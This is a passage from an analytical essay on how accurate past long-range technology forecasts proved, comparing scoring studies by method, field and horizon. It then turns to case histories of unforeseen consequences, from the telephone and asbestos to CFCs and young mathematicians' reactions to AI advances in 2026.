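| Horizon | Checked 36 to 86 years later | 33 years | 20 to 30 years | 10 years or more |
| Judges | Wise | Eight experts from industry and universities | Ten senior US Army scientists | Analysts at a consultancy |
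| What counted as success | The prediction had come true or was on the way to it | The innovation had arrived by 2000, in the judges' average opinion | Somebody, anywhere, had a tested system, or one on sale or in trial use | The event happened close enough to the forecast date |
| Result | Under half | About 45% | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 | 35% |

The results in the bottom row are based on different tests of accuracy. Suppose somebody forecast in 1996 that a new scouting drone would appear in 2020. Mullins allows an error of 30% of the forecast horizon, or about seven years for this 24-year forecast, so the drone would have to appear between 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail her test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which doesn't penalize early arrival. If the drone appeared in 2025, the forecast would pass her test but fail theirs, because the drone arrived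 after 2020.

Several of Kott and Perconti's choices probably raised the forecasts' accuracy score. They dropped statements that were too vague to judge. Some of those they kept were easy to get right, such as the forecast that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. They also required only that a working system exist, not that any army had bought it, because armies often wait for a war before buying. Other features kept the score down. The judges had to assess forecasts for 2020 about two years early, and some forecasts contradicted each other. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected none on any ground or air platform.

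Measured accuracy also depends on who judges the forecasts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright's panel graded each innovation on a five-point scale. The judges differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred. The futurist Andy Hines later reviewed the same hundred, trying to be strict, and found that 49% had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25% had come close. A more generous judge could have reported 74%. Mullins's analysts counted 12 of the 32 forecasts they checked from the same book as successes, or 38%.

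Accuracy estimates differ far more for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting a singularity. An admiring article credited him with 86% accuracy and cited a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. The blogger Dan Luu checked that list and put the figure at 7%.

### Results by method and horizon

Mullins wanted to know which kinds of forecast do best. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

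| Method | Came true on time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numerical data | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numerical data | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Forecasts based on numerical trends were significantly more accurate than those from scenarios and experts, but not significantly more accurate than those from models. This is weaker evidence about methods than it seems, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study and all the non-numerical trend forecasts came from one NASA report. We can't tell from these figures whether experts in general forecast badly or only that group did.

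Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, and concludes that every method beats guessing. Forecasts based on numerical trends do so by a large margin, but the conclusion doesn't follow for experts, who scored below 21%. Her test could only detect whether a method was worse than guessing, so passing it isn't evidence that a method was better.

The success rate barely varied with the length of the forecast. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years, and 36% for more than 20 years. But the permitted error grows with the horizon, so similar success rates mean that the longer forecasts were less exact. A ten-year forecast can be three years out and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can be nine years out.

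*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that horizon did matter. Method and horizon were the only two of nine attributes with a significant influence on accuracy. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods. Mullins applied the same 30% rule to long-range technology forecasts from a different set of documents, which Mullins's client had picked partly for their analytical rigour, and passed 37% of them, more than double the earlier 14%.

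Mullins also reports that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This finding covers only events that had happened by the time of the study, because the error can't be measured without an actual date. She could measure it for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical sample. If some of the other events are still to come, the forecasts for those were too early by an unknown number of years.

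### Why computing was forecast so well

In Albright's study, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communications were the most accurate. About 80% of them came true, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Because computing changed so quickly, this suggests that speed alone does not make technology unpredictable. The judges gave some of their highest grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and their lowest to those of human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

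Kott and Perconti found a similar difference thirty years later. Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at targets in plain view scored 0.50.

Albright thinks steady trends made computing and communication easier to forecast. By 1967 computers and communication equipment were clearly becoming more capable and cheaper, and both trends continued. A forecaster could extend them and ask what people would do with a machine a thousand times as powerful. Forecasters had no comparable trend for hibernation. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which it is easier to predict when a technology will reach a given level if it improves quickly than if it improves slowly, given equal uncertainty about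 the rate.

The scoring also favours fast-moving fields. A forecast that a device will exist by 2000 passes whether the device arrives in 1975 or 1999, so forecasters who badly underestimated the speed of computing would still have scored well. Fye and colleagues provide a partial check, because they count a forecast as a failure if the device arrives much too early. They too found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though nothing in their data explained why. The advantage of computing is therefore probably real, but Albright's figures may exaggerate it.

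A steady trend helps forecasters only while the trend continues. Kurzweil relied on exponential growth more than almost any other forecaster. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* summarises two assessments of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by nearly three to one.

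Luu blames this on Kurzweil's habit of finding accelerating growth everywhere. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Even in computing, according to Luu, engineers widely expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, for reasons taught in undergraduate courses, although the growth curve alone didn't show this.

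Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject deeply, but Wise found that specialists were no better than anyone else at forecasting developments in their own fields. Wise's evidence is probably more reliable on this point, because Luu took most of the poor forecasters from Wikipedia's list of futurists but picked the good ones from memory, and admits that this could bias the comparison.

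High scores for computing forecasts also don't count the technologies that forecasters failed to mention. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) is unusual in counting these omissions. Funk examined forty "breakthrough" technologies that the magazine *Technology Review* selected between 2001 and 2005 and looked up their market sizes, mostly for 2015. Only four had sales above $10 billion, fourteen had less than $100 million, and seven were too vague to score. Eight technologies that the magazine never selected had passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion, cloud computing at $175 billion and tablet computers at $60 billion.

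The magazine had picked four of the twelve large successes in the study, and the true share is probably lower, because Funk did not try to list every success the magazine missed. Most of the omissions were in computing. Funk thinks the editors paid too much attention to university science and too little to the products that companies could build as components improved. He measured success by sales, which are a rough guide to importance, and the results depend on the year of scoring. He put sales of natural language processing, one of the 2001 choices, at between $1 billion and $5 billion, and it would rank much higher today.

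Yokoo, in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains that Japan is the only country to have run government surveys forecasting technology without a break, using the Delphi method, and that expert groups later checked which of the predicted technologies had arrived. Writing on the same checks in *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, Yokoo (2010) reports that the share that had arrived was highest for the environment, safety, health and the life sciences, and low for transport and energy. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure. In communications, the experts also mentioned that another technology had done the job instead, so the forecast had correctly identified what people would want but not the device that would provide it.

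### Devices and their effects

Wise found that predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

Figures from Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, allow a similar comparison. At Karnofsky's request, Arb searched the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It collected 475 files, about a third of their published nonfiction, and scored the predictions it found. Some were about technology alone, and others were about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for predictions at least thirty years ahead and separate figures for those about technology alone, so the score for the rest can be found by subtraction. These figures exclude predictions that Arb considered ambiguous.

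| | Technology alone | Technology with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 correct (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers' predictions were less accurate when they involved people. The difficulty of predicting society may not be the only reason, because a social prediction can also depend on a mistaken technical one. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 even ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. They did not, so any prediction he had made about how such vehicles would change cities would also have failed, however well he understood cities.

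Social subjects are not always harder to forecast than technical ones. In Mullins's sample, forecasts about population did best, at 41%, slightly ahead of technology at 37%. Many of the people in a population forecast, like the seventy-year-olds of 2050, are already alive. Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%.

The high score for military forecasts is of little help to an assessor because Kott and Perconti excluded their sources' predictions about how armies would fight, although they thought many of them prescient. One forecast on their list, which sounds correct, described small drones that soldiers could launch to look several hundred yards ahead. Someone could have known in 1996 that such drones were coming without knowing how they would change a battle, or how police forces and wedding photographers would use them.

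### Problems with the old forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why the record is hard to interpret. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far to trust long-range forecasts.

Vague wording is one reason the accuracy of long-range forecasts is hard to judge. One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet qualifies if wide access means thousands of users, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Another forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no limit given for how often they could be wrong. Some forecasts are precise enough to check, such as a 1980 prediction that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion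 in 2000. But researchers who keep only the precise forecasts end up with an unusual sample, probably with too many about things that governments already count.

Old forecasts rarely come with probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. A forecaster who got half of their predictions right was well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each 90%. Scorers sometimes also remove the uncertainty that a forecast did express. When a source had written that a technology might be possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a plain statement that it would be available by 2020.

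Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with about 90% to 95% of the estimates behind their list of a hundred likely innovations. For a shorter list of less likely ones, they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser reads this as odds from one-to-five to five-to-one, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each of the hundred likelier innovations must, in their view, have had a chance above 83%. Only about 45% of the hundred arrived. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time. If Kahn and Wiener meant their figures as forecasts, they were extremely overconfident, but they may not have, since they said their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

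It is also hard to know how well a forecaster could have scored without skill. Some correct predictions take little, such as Heinlein's that nobody would invent time travel. A study that Kott and Perconti describe handled this problem better than most. In 1981 its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. The forecasters did not get this score by saying yes to everything, and a person tossing a coin would get 13 or more right only about 5% of the time. But 18 predictions in one field are too few to support a general conclusion.

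Finally, the forecasts people remember are not a fair sample. In 2014, journalists celebrated Asimov's predictions from fifty years earlier as highly accurate, without counting the misses. Across all the Asimov nonfiction that Arb searched, his accuracy was 44%. People who think forecasting is hopeless cite famous blunders instead. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments on either side consist of such examples.

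### Two readings of the record

Muehlhauser looked for a study without these faults that scored a large and varied collection of long-range forecasts, but did not find one. He also thought Mullins's results were hard to learn from, and he was not convinced by her estimate of how well random guessing would do. He concluded that the old forecasts provide little evidence either way about whether long-range forecasting works. He proposed that Open Philanthropy keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities attached and check them as they came due.

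Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of the same organisation, accepts that there is no clear standard for a good score, but he is more encouraged. He chose the three science-fiction writers because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Asimov impressed him most, having correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014 and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He thought Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and would call the three together "mediocre" but not clueless. He concludes that people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish mainly because they express too much confidence.

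Karnofsky uses this conclusion to defend his argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Readers often object that nobody can foresee such things. He reasons that if novelists guessing casually were right about half the time, people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

Karnofsky's case depends on the predictions having been difficult, and the evidence for that is thin. Arb graded each prediction for difficulty, but its graders already knew how things had turned out. Clarke was right about 58% of his difficult predictions but only 47% of all his predictions. He may have been better at difficult predictions, the grades may not have measured difficulty well, or the 24 difficult predictions may be too few to tell. Heinlein got one of his seventeen difficult predictions right. Luu found much lower accuracy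 than Karnofsky did, with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the futurist Patrick Dixon, although Luu evidently graded severely.

People who worked from steady trends in 1967 described the communications of 2000 well enough to have helped a telephone company, so the strongest form of pessimism about long-range forecasts is wrong. But planners cannot get from the record a general figure for how far to trust a thirty-year forecast. Karnofsky's 40% to 50% is an average over very different kinds of prediction, and a planner who applied it to both hibernation and satellite television would have been badly wrong about both.

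### Whether accuracy has changed

The researchers judged each set of forecasts by a different rule, so their results don't show whether forecasts became more or less accurate over time. Under half of the predictions from 1890 to 1940 came true, as did 45% of those from 1967 and about three quarters of those from the 1990s. Of the forty technologies that *Technology Review* chose after 2000, only four became large markets.

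Mullins applied the same rule to forecasts from almost four decades. Her figures for each report make it possible to group the forecasts by date, though she does not do so herself.

| Date of report | Came true on time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 to 1969 | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| 1970s | 66 of 178 | 37% |
| 1980 to 1983 | 27 of 66 | 41% |
| 1990 to 2000 | 19 of 54 | 35% |

There is no sign of a decline in accuracy, and little sign of any other trend, because single reports have so much influence. Without the 1964 RAND study, the share of accurate forecasts for the 1960s would be 40%. The reports also cover different subjects, and three of the sixteen contributed more than 40% of the forecasts.

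The Japanese surveys are a better source because they repeatedly asked similar questions as part of the same programme. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute IFENG, shows how many of the predicted technologies existed about twenty years after each survey. The last column gives half credit for partial success.

| Survey published | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | With half credit |
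|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 53% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 46% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

Full success became rarer with every survey, which is consistent with the decline that Lübbe and others would expect, but the share of technologies that had not arrived at all was slightly lower for the last survey than for the first. The trend therefore depends heavily on where the judges drew the line between full and partial success, and different experts drew it each time. The surveys cover up to thirty years, so some technologies were not yet due after twenty, and the later surveys may have included more of these or more ambitious technologies.

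Accelerating change would also be an odd explanation for a fall in fully successful forecasts. If technology had begun to move faster than the experts expected, more of their predictions should have come true within twenty years. Judging by the figures, some of the predicted technologies seem to have arrived more slowly than the experts had hoped. Acceleration could still be responsible where a rival technology arrived first and made the predicted one unnecessary, as happened in communications, but technical difficulty was the more common reason.

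None of these studies could have detected a recent decline in the accuracy of long-range forecasts, because twenty-year forecasts made after 2006 have not yet reached their target dates. Most of the current worry about the speed of AI concerns the years since 2006.

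## What case histories show about unforeseen consequences

Scored forecasts show how often people were wrong, but they seldom show why. Wise found that Americans predicted technologies more accurately than their effects, and the histories of particular technologies help explain the difference. These histories can also show whether anyone had predicted a harm that later surprised the public.

### Merton's five causes

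In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1936) drew up the standard list of reasons why people who act with a purpose so often get results they did not expect. These results need not be bad. He also warned that it is hard to establish afterwards what people had expected, because they may claim to have intended whatever happened, like a rider who falls off a horse and says he was dismounting.

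One cause of unforeseen consequences is ignorance. When Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally began testing X-ray tubes on his own hands in 1896, nobody knew that the rays could cause cancer. He died of it in 1904. Merton added that some ignorance is reasonable, since investigating takes time and money, and people who have to act soon can't investigate everything.

People may also have the facts and misjudge them, which Merton called error. A common mistake is to assume that what worked before will work again. Lübbe's textile manufacturer in St Gallen would have made this mistake if he had expected his new machines to last thirty years because the old ones had.

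Merton's third cause was the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they disregard everything else. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. Scientists wrote to warn Midgley, and he got lead poisoning himself, but the company still began selling leaded petrol in 1923.

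Basic values can have the same effect. If people feel that an action is simply right, they may not ask what else it will do. From the 1970s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh sank wells so that children would not die from drinking dirty surface water. For years nobody routinely tested the wells for arsenic. Officials confirmed the contamination in 1993, when tens of millions of people were already drinking from wells in the affected areas. Ignorance contributed too, and in most cases several of Merton's causes overlap.

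A public prediction can turn out false because people act on it. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few important systems failed. Some critics concluded that the danger had never been serious, and the outcome alone can't prove them wrong.

Merton was writing about what the person acting expects. An outsider may expect something different, so a consequence that a company never considered may have been obvious to a factory inspector. Of the causes Merton listed, ignorance is the most likely to surprise everyone. When the cause is immediate interest or basic values, a search may turn up someone who gave a warning.

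### The telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied old predictions about the telephone in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He tried to be more systematic than most people who study old predictions, who begin with the ones they remember. He and his students searched what developers, journalists, historians and social scientists had written about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War. They collected statements about its effects on society, then examined which had proved right, who had made them, and how they had made them.

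Elon University's online history of the telephone summarises the collection. People expected the telephone to help families and firms move out of cities, discourage letter writing, take business from the post office, change how armies fought, and help doctors, the police and criminals. Much of this happened. They also expected it to bring world peace. In the 1890s John J. Carty, later chief engineer of AT&T, imagined a worldwide telephone system that would require a common language and join everyone in one brotherhood.

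Pool found that the best forecasts came mainly from the people developing the telephone. In 1878 most telephones linked two fixed points, such as a factory and its owner's house. That year Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors describing wires that would run from a central office to homes, shops and factories, much as gas and water pipes did. The office would connect any two of them on request, and further lines would link the offices of different cities. By contrast, the forecast that telephones would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the developers or experts on policing.

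Pool's explanation was that the developers combined technical knowledge with market analysis, asking both what the device could do and who would pay for it. Either kind of knowledge could mislead on its own. William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, knew the market for messages as well as anyone. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes how he turned down a chance to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876, when his company had over seven thousand offices and its traffic had more than tripled in a decade. Orton made an error in Merton's sense, because he judged the telephone by how it fitted his existing business.

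Some forecasts that sound foolish were better reasoned than Orton's. William Preece of the British Post Office said in 1878 that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of servants and errand boys. He was comparing the price of the device with the price of the alternative, as Pool recommended, and Britain did adopt the telephone more slowly.

Another explanation for the developers' success is that they could make their own forecasts come true. Bell's letter was a business plan as well as a prediction, and his company helped to fulfil the forecast by building the exchanges he described, as the planners in Collingridge's hedging circle helped to fulfil theirs. An independent assessor who had read the same technical papers and market figures would not have had this advantage. Pool's finding therefore supports asking developers what they intend to build, but it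 is weaker evidence that they foresee effects they don't control.

People at the time also did not agree that the telephone was for conversation. Bell impressed the judges at the 1876 exhibition in Philadelphia with a recital of Hamlet's soliloquy over the wire. In Hungary, Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in 1893 that offered news, stock prices, concerts and theatre, and gained more than six thousand subscribers. Those who had expected the public to want concerts at home were right, but they had expected the telephone to provide them, and radio later did this better.

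The telephone also had opposite effects. It helped cities to spread by letting managers work far from their factories. But Carty argued in 1908 that skyscrapers depended on it, because without telephones their lifts would be full of messengers. Someone who predicted either effect would have been right, but a city planner would have needed to know which was larger. The effects on privacy were mixed too. Operators and neighbours listened in on calls, but the telephone spared people unexpected visits and let them exchange news without writing it down.

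### Forecasts of life with computers

Pool had made forecasts of his own fifteen years earlier, as one of fourteen contributors to *Toward the Year 2018*, which the Foreign Policy Association, an American educational organisation, published in 1968. The historian Jill Lepore reread the book at the end of 2018. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, quotes her conclusions that most of the machines the contributors expected now existed, and that most had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated in 1968".

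Her own examples fit the second conclusion badly. John R. Pierce of Bell Labs predicted that pictures, text and remote control of computers would spread almost as widely as the telephone, but he added that he could not guess what this would do to the world. He therefore made no forecast of the consequences that could turn out wrong. Pool foresaw the threat to privacy quite precisely. He predicted that a researcher at a desk would be able to combine shoppers' purchases with their school test results and their families' unemployment records. He asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do so, but said that this was not the place to speculate.

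In a radio interview, WSHU's *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018), Lepore said that nearly all the contributors thought the machines would be wonderful and failed to think about whether anyone should build them. This criticism of the book is convincing, but it concerns inattention more than bad prediction. The French writer Jacques Ellul had already made it in 1964 about scientists who described the year 2000.

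Paul Collins had a better opinion of the book. In a review excerpted in Bunk's *The 1968 Book That Tried to Predict the World of 2018*, he thought that for every amusing mistake there was a prediction uncomfortably close to the truth. One contributor expected nuclear breeder reactors to supply more of America's energy while natural gas declined, but the reverse happened. According to a passage quoted in *It is easy to predict the future of computing* (Greenspun, 2018), the book was most reliable on computers in daily life, including the "upheaval in privacy". Neither Lepore nor Collins published a count of correct and incorrect predictions, so two careful readers could reach nearly opposite verdicts on the same essays.

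John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and colleagues at the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, wrote the 1982 report *Teletext and Videotex in the United States* for the National Science Foundation. Teletext sent pages of text along with a television signal. Videotex was a two-way service that let households use a terminal to request information or send instructions over a telephone line or cable.

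The report estimated that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, but hardly any did. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder opened a videotex service in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986, after attracting about 20,000 subscribers and losing about $50 million. However, a government survey in August 2000 found that 41.5% of households had internet access at home.

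The report also came close to predicting how people would use such a service. It expected them to shop from home and do much of their work there, which would blur the line between house and office. It also expected them to choose friends by shared interests and meet them electronically. The service would give people more choice of information, but it would also give others new ways to manipulate them. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* presents the report as a success, whereas a review by Goldstein (2011) of a book on new media cites videotex as a product whose success forecasters overestimated. Both judgements are correct, because a privacy regulator could have used the report for thirty years even though an investor in videotex terminals would have lost money.

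Tydeman and colleagues had asked what people would want from a screen connected to a distant computer, and the answer didn't depend much on how the connection worked. The need was easier to identify than the device, as it was with the telephone concerts and the communications forecasts that Japanese experts later checked. The close match between 40% and 41.5% is partly luck. Tydeman and colleagues had no way to foresee the World Wide Web, and home working did not become common until the pandemic of 2020.

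### Ignored harms and real surprises

In privacy, at least, people had a warning and did little about it. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) looks for the same pattern in fourteen case histories from health and the environment, including overfishing, radiation, acid rain and mad cow disease. For each, it examines when someone first had reasonable grounds for concern and what the authorities then did. In many cases, the first warning came decades before effective action.

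Asbestos is the clearest example. Manufacturers valued the mineral because its fibres resist fire. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among workers at one textile factory. By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in 66% of those who had worked longest with asbestos in one factory. Rules introduced in 1931 covered manufacturing, but not the builders and shipyard workers who handled the finished product. Britain banned the last common form in 1999, a century after Deane's report.

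Immediate interest, in Merton's sense, explains most of the delay in acting on what inspectors had found about asbestos. Asbestos was cheap and useful, the firms that sold it had a financial motive to doubt the evidence, and the workers who breathed the dust usually became ill many years later. More accurate forecasting would have added little to what the inspectors had already recorded.

But asbestos also caused a disease that none of the early inspectors had predicted. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, nearly all in people who had been exposed to asbestos. Some had only lived near the mines. The European Environment Agency classes this cancer as a surprise before 1959. Acting on the inspectors' warnings would still have helped, because keeping dust out of workers' lungs to prevent scarring would also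 have prevented many of the cancers. A Dutch estimate in the same report is that banning asbestos in 1965, when the link was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

No warning of this kind existed for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which the European Environment Agency also classes as a surprise. Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, developed them in 1928 to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants. In 1930 he demonstrated their safety by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. They were safe for the people who used them. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

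CFCs do damage because they are stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote with colleagues that the compounds posed no conceivable hazard. The following year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the chemical argument that CFCs threatened the ozone layer.

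Apparently nobody predicted the harm for 46 years, and the cause was ignorance. Midgley could have been more careful and tested CFCs on animals for a decade without finding anything wrong. After 1974, scientists expected a gradual loss of ozone over much of the world, but in 1985 British researchers reported that October ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Models of ozone loss had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

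Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, only thirteen years after the first warning. The case is also an example of Merton's fifth cause, because the forecasts of severe ozone loss helped bring about the treaty that kept them from coming true. The Collingridge dilemma was less severe than it might have been, since manufacturers could make substitutes and most people did not care which gas was in their refrigerator.

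The same inventor can produce different kinds of surprise, as Midgley did with leaded petrol and CFCs. A regulator could have stopped leaded petrol in 1923 by listening to doctors. Stopping CFCs in 1930 would have required atmospheric chemistry that did not yet exist. Aerosol cans could have used other gases, which would have limited the damage from CFCs, but nobody then had a reason to ask for this.

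### Young mathematicians in 2026

In these histories the consequences took years or decades to become clear, but a case from 2026 moved much faster. Researchers had closely tracked AI's progress in mathematics with tests such as FrontierMath. In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, and in September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the flow of fluids.

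In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and recent PhDs. They asked whether respondents had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics "over the last couple of months". According to the Indian news outlet Aaj Tak, about 70% said less likely and 9% said more likely. About 76% expected AI to make permanent university posts harder to get, and a similar share felt less desire to struggle with hard problems. VietNamNet probably confused two of the questions when it reported, in *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*, that nearly 76% were less likely to stay.

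As The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* points out, respondents were judging how their odds of staying had changed, and what they eventually do may be different. The 70% figure also doesn't show how far those odds fell. Someone whose chance of staying went from 30% to 25% counts the same as someone whose chance went from 80% to 10%. Many would have left anyway. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites figures for science and engineering in which 53% leave academia straight after the PhD and only 30% obtain a permanent post. The survey was an online form, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in, but selection alone would hardly explain a majority this large.

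Several people had predicted trouble for the mathematics profession. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, warned that AI might disrupt faculty job numbers, funding priorities and how journals work. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, said that AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians currently do (in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). The blogger tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, expected early-career mathematicians to leave en masse within five years.

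Others were reassuring. In February Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, who thought mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blog's author agreed but warned that this could change quickly. In March a doctoral student, seewoo5 (2026), in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, told peers not to worry too much, but added that the advice might be out of date for later readers. Many of the roughly twenty mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed in July expected AI to complement their work in the near future.

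People had predicted the threat to careers, but the prediction was not generally accepted, and they disagreed about how soon the threat would come. Students became discouraged before most of the predicted causes had occurred. Universities had not had time to cut many posts in two months, but students could already imagine that they would. Doctoral students have to decide now about the next ten years, so they react to a forecast almost as strongly as to an event.

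It is harder to say whether anyone had predicted the narrower effects, such as some respondents' new reluctance to share unfinished research. The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* also reports that PhD students in India were anxious about discussing current work in case an AI system solved the problem first. This higher-order effect could matter more to mathematics than the loss of some jobs, because mathematicians learn a great deal from one another's incomplete ideas. Its absence from a few essays doesn't show that nobody predicted it.

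Merton's fifth cause makes the outcome uncertain. If many students leave because of a forecast that there will be too few jobs, those who stay will face less competition, and the forecast will turn out partly wrong. But if universities respond to the departures by closing doctoral programmes, the forecast will have helped to cause the shortage of jobs. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, urged colleagues to work out what needs protecting before it is irreversibly destroyed. A university can restore a research budget in a year, but replacing a generation of mathematicians who had gone into other work would take much longer.

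### How hindsight chooses the cases

Historians choose cases whose outcomes they already know. They write about asbestos because it killed people, and about the telephone because nearly everyone came to own one. The European Environment Agency's cases show that warnings often came before disasters, but a regulator needs to know what share of all warnings were followed by disaster.

The share of disasters that had an early warning can be very different from the share of warnings that prove right, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 technologies turn out to do serious harm, and that somebody had warned about 40 of them. Then 80% of the disasters had an early warning. But suppose people had also warned about 200 of the 950 harmless technologies. Then only 40 of the 240 warnings, or one in six, were right. A regulator who ignores a warning might still be making a mistake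 if the harm is severe enough, but the mistake is less obvious than a history of asbestos suggests.

The European Environment Agency took up this problem in a second volume in 2013. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were cases of needless regulation. In many of the others, the danger was real or still in dispute. This is useful evidence against the claim that regulators constantly act on imaginary risks. It doesn't supply the missing rate either, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of alleged false alarms, and nobody has a list of all the warnings ever given.

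Case histories don't give a rate of unforeseen consequences for any period, so they can't show a trend. The telephone histories can't show that people foresaw more in 1878 than they do now, because Pool chose a technology that people had written a great deal about. The mathematicians' case came to attention within weeks because three researchers happened to ask. Slower or less noticeable effects of the same AI systems may not appear in any history until 2040.

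Even a well-documented case can leave the causes in doubt. After years of studying the telephone, Pool concluded that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction" (quoted in American Heritage). He could find out who had expected the telephone to move people out of cities and who had expected it to draw them in, but to measure either effect he would have needed to know what those cities would have looked like without it.

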